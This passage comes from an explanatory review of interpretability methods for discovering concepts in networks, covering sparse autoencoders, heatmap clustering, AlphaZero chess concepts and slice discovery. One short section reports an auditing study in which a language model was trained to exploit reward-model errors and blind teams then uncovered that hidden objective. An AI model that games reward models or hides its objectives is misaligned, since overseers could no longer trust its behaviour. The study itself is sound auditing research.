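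More documents won't help with concepts that no single direction can represent. Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge that HARP's operations are linear, so they can't capture some combinations of properties, or computations that take several steps across layers. Suppose the inputs that show a concept lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the inputs without it lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and HARP's tool returns an error. A search from (1, 1) would still find other inputs near (1, 1), and someone reading the snippets might recognise what they share. The agent could name the concept too, but without a vector to project out, it couldn't run its own check.

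## Whether these methods find concepts nobody anticipated

HARP's agent identified the topics of congressional bills without a list of candidates, but topics such as taxation and education are unsurprising. An analyst can fail to anticipate a concept in three ways. The concept may be unlisted, meaning that it is missing from the labelled list. It may be unsuspected, meaning that it is familiar, and perhaps even listed, but nobody expected this particular network to rely on it. Or it may be unnamed, meaning that people have no word for it.

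| Concept | Example | Evidence that a method found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | Compound words, which form a cluster in BERT but match no standard tag | The list lacks the concept, and people can label new inputs for it consistently |
| Unsuspected | A copyright tag that a classifier uses to recognise horses | Analysts wrote down their expectations beforehand, and changing the concept changes the output |
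| Unnamed | A kind of chess plan that players have no term for | People who study examples can apply the concept to new cases, and do better than people who studied other examples |

A concept missing from a predefined list is the easiest kind of discovery to demonstrate and the least impressive, because any list could have been longer. Whether a concept was unsuspected depends on who was looking. A written record of what they expected beforehand matters, because almost any shortcut a network has learned seems obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

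Showing that a concept is unnamed is the hardest part. A phrase can usually describe a concept that has no single word, so a stricter requirement would be that no short description lets people sort new examples as well as they can after studying examples.

### When the concept is an input and when it is an output

Much of the recent argument about discovery concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs do poorly when the concept is given in advance, as in checking whether a text mentions dogs, and well when the task is to find the concept, as in working out what makes people click on a headline.

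They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it would answer the question. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher might not know that it predicts clicks. In the terms above, their argument is about unsuspected concepts and does not address unnamed ones.

They were responding to two large studies with negative results, after which an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority. In one, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained probes on up to 128 SAE features per task and compared them with five ordinary methods trained directly on the activations, including a nearest-neighbour classifier.

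For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. SAE probes were the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French.

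The other study, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested 500 concepts on two Gemma models. A language model wrote the examples, and each method had to detect the concept in a text and steer the Gemma model to write about it. A language-model judge scored the steering from 0 to 2, on the same three criteria as HARP's steering test.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
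| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature that the concept's description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The 500 concepts came from published descriptions of the SAE's own features, which should have favoured the SAE. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, while the features with those descriptions scored 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the feature closed that gap, so the SAE usually had a suitable feature, but the description was attached to a different one. Wu and colleagues also note that the automatic descriptions tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

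This is awkward for Peng and colleagues, because people using an SAE for discovery normally read those descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering when they labelled features by matching their activity to the tags people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels and a steering strength tuned for each feature, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, though not to prompting. But the labels could only be tags somebody had already used, so the improvement again depended on an existing list.

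Peng and colleagues attribute the negative results partly to SAE reconstructions leaving out some of the information in the original activation. A probe trained directly on the activation can use that information. Prompting steers well because developers train language models to follow instructions.

In discovery, an SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher keeps those that meet some criterion. An unreliable feature would give wrong answers in a detection task, but here it only wastes some of the researcher's time, because the researcher can check a candidate without the SAE. For example, if the hypothesis is "surprise", someone can label headlines for surprise and see whether those headlines get more clicks.

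### What the positive results show

The main positive example is a method by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It works in three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that a network computes for whole texts such as headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict a target, such as the number of clicks.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate each selected feature and texts that don't activate it at all, and ask what distinguishes them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes this contrast and extends the second step to allow for other variables.

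On real data, Movva and colleagues found about twice as many statistically significant relationships with their method as with rival methods, including new ones about partisan differences in congressional speeches. On artificial datasets, where they knew the right hypotheses, their method beat the rivals by at least 0.06 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right hypotheses without proposing many wrong ones. The artificial datasets are more relevant here because the researchers could count the concepts that the method missed.

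Peng and Movva led both this study and the position paper, so the position paper's main example is their own method. The results also concern what predicts people's behaviour, so a feature for surprise may show that the embeddings contain a concept related to clicks, but it doesn't show that any network uses that concept to reach an answer.

Their other main example does concern a network's workings. Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for a rhyming couplet, and its first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, they found active features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that ended that line. They changed these features to confirm that the model was planning the rhyme.

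These methods sometimes produce hypotheses about things few people would think to list. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to compare the answers of different language models. Many of its hypotheses are about style, such as whether an answer ends with an offer of further help, but one is about whether an answer contains corrupted characters.

Kantamneni and colleagues provide the best evidence against a special role for SAEs in discovery. They noticed an SAE feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from the label for 25% of 1,000 sentences. In another dataset, a punctuation feature distinguished AI-written from human-written texts with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more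 often ended with a full stop.

Nobody had suspected either flaw, so both were discoveries in Peng and colleagues' sense. But ordinary classifiers trained on the activations revealed the same problems. When the researchers ran the second classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

However, they found both flaws with the SAE first, and a known flaw is easier to find again. An ordinary classifier also gives only one direction, which may mix several concepts, while an SAE can separate them. A fair comparison would give the SAE to one group of analysts and the classifier to another, without telling either group what was wrong with the data.

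### Does the argument extend to other methods?

Analysts can use the same check on a concept from any source, whether an SAE, a cluster or a guess. For example, if a neighbour list suggests "units of measurement", the analyst can label new words for that concept and train a probe.

The part about supplying candidates doesn't extend as easily to neighbour searches, because each search shows only the area around one query. An analyst who wants to know which concept predicts an outcome has to run many searches and combine the results. Nearest-neighbour methods can also fall on either side of Peng and colleagues' distinction. Kantamneni and colleagues used one as a classifier for concepts they had already labelled, whereas someone reading an unlabelled list uses the same distances to look for a concept.

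Clustering gives a complete list of groups, but it puts each input in only one, so it can miss an important concept that varies within the groups. Suppose readers click on 8% of the headlines that express surprise and 4% of the others, and that a quarter of the headlines on every subject express surprise. If the clusters follow subject, every cluster has an average click rate of 5%, and knowing a headline's cluster doesn't help predict clicks. A feature for surprise would separate the headlines with the 8% click rate from those with the 4% rate.

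Prototype networks also provide a list, and their prototypes contribute directly to the answer. That makes them well suited to finding unsuspected shortcuts that distinguish the classes, but not to finding concepts the classes share.

### The copyright tag on the horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, studied an older kind of image classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses very well. They used heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to an answer, and found that the classifier often relied on the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there with copyright information. Many researchers had used the dataset, which has 9,963 images, but apparently none had noticed that the tag was much more common on horse photographs than on others.

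They confirmed the explanation by changing the pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but barely changed the answer of a neural network trained on the same dataset. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

People often give this as an example of discovery by clustering, but the researchers first noticed the tag while looking at individual heatmaps. They then developed an automatic method, spectral relevance analysis, to examine a whole dataset:

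1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which uses the similarities between all pairs.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering computes. A large gap suggests clearly separate groups.

For horses, this gave four groups. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it responded to source tags, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

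Clustering the neural network's heatmaps for aeroplanes showed that it was using the padding at the edges of photographs to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had not suspected. They had added the padding to make the photographs square, and in aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue like the sky. They had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem, so the discovery depended on clustering. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed considerably, which confirmed the finding.

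The method compares heatmaps rather than activations, which probably helped in these cases. The tag and the padding were always near the edges, so their heatmaps looked alike. Compression artefacts, like those that Hoffmann and colleagues planted in bird photographs, cover the whole picture and would be much harder to recognise in a heatmap. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* notes that standard validation misses shortcuts of this kind. This is expected if the test images have the same tags as the training images.

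A more recent method, *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), starts with words. A model that handles both images and text proposes descriptions of unlabelled photographs. CLIP then scores each description by how well it picks out its own photograph from a large batch, and training makes the model more likely to produce descriptions that score highly. On photographs of skin lesions, the resulting concepts included the coloured patches that appear beside benign lesions.

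Xiang and colleagues used these concepts to find training photographs with patches. Of the photographs they flagged, 95.5% had patches, and they found 83.4% of all the photographs with patches. When they removed the flagged photographs and retrained a classifier, the error rate that patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%. Researchers already knew about this shortcut, although nobody had put "coloured patch" on a list for the method. The descriptions come from the photographs, so only the retraining shows that the patches affected a classifier.

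### A blind search for a planted objective

The clearest blind test is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this, and three worked out its objective.

This is good evidence that people can find an unsuspected property without a list. It's weaker evidence for any one method, because the successful teams combined SAEs with searches of the training data and prompts meant to provoke the behaviour. Participants in such an exercise also know there is probably something to find, which is often not true of an ordinary model.

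### Chess plans without names

The best candidates for unnamed concepts come from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that strong human players didn't already have, and then teach them to grandmasters.

They began with pairs of continuations from the same position, one that AlphaZero chose and one it considered and rejected. For each concept, they looked for a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the activations was at least as high along the chosen continuation as along the rejected one. To capture plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison. This resembles a search with contrast examples, except that the contrast comes from AlphaZero's choices, so nobody has to decide which property to vary.

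Three filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Late learning.** They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The later version was 75 rating points stronger, enough to score about 68% against the earlier one.
- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept strongly, then tested it on other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
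- **Novelty.** They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and computed a set of basis vectors from the activations for each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's basis vectors could rebuild its vector more accurately, however many of them they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Both sets of activations that the novelty filter compares come from AlphaZero. The filter therefore measures whether a concept fits the positions that arise in human games, which isn't quite the same as whether people know the concept. Players might understand a plan but rarely get the chance to use it.

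In the human study, four grandmasters each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, four per concept, so the gains were five, three, two and one correct answers. The later puzzles may also have been easier.

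No grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, so the players may have learned something general about AlphaZero's style rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, and positions that illustrated a concept helped considerably more than random ones.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square, while AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn advance, and then brought it back. The researchers acknowledge that provoking a weakness like this is a familiar idea. The new element seemed to be that the pawn's new position made a long-term queen sacrifice possible several moves later. On other puzzles for the same concept, this player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

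The researchers describe the concept in ordinary chess terms, as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and connect it with gaining space. So the study seems to have found unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. That is still a discovery, and the grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", but it isn't strong evidence for a concept that human vocabulary can't express.

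Another experiment tested whether AlphaZero used its concept vectors. Moving an activation towards the vector for a strategic theme helped AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme. However, people had already labelled these themes, so the result is stronger evidence for the method than for the new concepts.

### Does a query already contain a suspicion?

An analyst who picks a query example, such as a photograph of a cow misclassified as a horse, already suspects something about how the network handles cows and horses. The analyst can instead select queries by rule, using every misclassified input or a random sample, or cluster the whole corpus. The researchers found the blue padding by clustering every aeroplane heatmap, without having suspected the edges beforehand.

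The choice of representation space also affects which groups a method finds, and this influence is harder to avoid. Dury (2026), in *From Topic to Transition Structure*, clustered about 25 million short passages from 9,766 books in two spaces. In ordinary text embeddings, the groups followed subject matter, so passages about fear were grouped together, as were passages about money. For the second space, Dury trained a small network to bring passages closer together if they occurred near each other in the same book. The groups then tended to reflect a passage's role in the text, such as a courtroom cross-examination or a confrontation between two characters.

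An analyst could study the first map for months without finding the groups in the second. Searching several layers or spaces makes missing such groups less likely, but someone still has to choose which layers or spaces to search.

### Can people find what they cannot name?

People and language models tend to use familiar words when they name a group. This is not a great obstacle for unlisted and unsuspected concepts, because familiar words are enough to describe them.

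Wrong descriptions of features are a more practical problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone scanning descriptions for geography would have missed it. Peng and colleagues suggest having a language model label whether new texts match a description and comparing those labels with the feature's activity, a check the Italian feature's description would presumably fail.

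If no description passes, the analyst can still keep the group. Schut and colleagues taught their chess concepts by example and tested whether people could use them. In other domains, the analyst can similarly show people part of the group and ask them to pick out the remaining members from among similar inputs that don't belong. If they succeed reliably, the members share something people can recognise, even if nobody can describe it.

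As with prototypes, the group should also appear in more than one training run. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different features.

### Themes in noise and concepts that do nothing

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people find themes in the top-scoring sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons. Searching for concepts that predict an outcome adds the risk of chance correlations. If an analyst tests 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% level, about 50 will look significant by chance, and a language model will write a plausible description of each.

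*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends testing hypotheses on as large a scale as they are generated. The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which for 1,000 features gives 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 each. Another option is to choose the 20 most promising features using half of the data and test only those on the other half, with a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

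A concept can pass these tests and still have no effect on the network's answers. Only an intervention can show whether it has one, and the best interventions both remove the concept and add it, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from images of horses and added it to an image of a car. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly favour steering as a check on a feature's label because it tests what the feature causes, whereas a theme in the top examples may come from the corpus.

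But steering with a large enough vector may make a model produce text about horses even if that direction doesn't normally affect its output. The analyst should therefore also remove the concept when it is present at its ordinary strength and see whether the model's answers change.

### How people read a model's errors

Slice discovery is one of the few areas where researchers have tested whether people can use unlabelled groups. Slice discovery algorithms look for slices, groups of similar inputs on which a model does unusually badly. A developer then looks at the images in a slice and tries to guess what causes the errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports a study of how people do this.

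Participants could often find a description that fitted most images in a slice, but the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images that fitted the description. Suppose 16 of the 20 misclassified photographs in a slice show dogs on snow. The developer may conclude that the model can't handle snow. But if the model correctly classifies 95% of all photographs of dogs on snow, the cause must be something else that those 16 have in common. The study therefore warns against judging an algorithm by how many images in a slice fit the same description.

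Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same slice. This makes any single hypothesis unreliable, but the variety can help if a team treats them all as possibilities. One person might suggest snow, another a low camera angle, and a third pictures taken at dusk. The team can then collect new photographs that vary one of these at a time. Asking people to agree on one description first would discard two of the three ideas untested.

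### Designing a test of discovery

None of these studies combines a planted concept, blind analysts, random controls and an intervention. A test that did so could work like this:

1. Pick a concept at random from a large pool, train a network to rely on it, and confirm that removing the concept from the inputs changes the network's answers.
2. Train a second network in the same way but without the planted concept.
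3. Give some analysts the method's groups from the first network, some the groups from the second, and some random groups of the same size. Don't tell them which they have, or whether there is anything to find.
4. Ask each analyst to write down a few hypotheses. Judges who don't know where the hypotheses came from compare them with the planted concept, using rules fixed in advance.
5. Let the analysts choose an intervention to test their favourite hypothesis before they learn the answer.

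The second network is needed because random groups alone are too weak a baseline. Nearby activations usually have related meanings, so the method's groups will look more coherent than random ones even if they don't reflect the planted concept. If analysts name the concept just as often from the unaltered network's groups, they must be getting it from the corpus or guessing.

The test also needs enough analysts. Suppose 14 of 20 analysts name the concept from the altered network's groups and 3 of 20 name it from the unaltered network's. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.001. With only five analysts per network, a similar gap, four against one, gives a p-value of 0.21.

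Planted concepts should vary in how hard they are to notice. A tag in one corner is easy to see once a method has gathered the right pictures, whereas heavy compression is almost invisible. If every planted concept were as easy to see as the tag, the test would overestimate how well the method finds shortcuts that arise by accident. It would also help to give another group of analysts only the inputs and the network's answers, to check whether they do just as well without the method.

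If researchers plant a concept they can describe, they test only whether analysts can find unsuspected concepts, not unnamed ones. To test for unnamed concepts, they could plant an arbitrary pattern with no common name, such as a texture generated by a formula, and score analysts on whether they recognise it in new images. In a study like the one with AlphaZero, researchers could teach some players a concept, show others random positions from AlphaZero's games, and then give both groups the same new puzzles.
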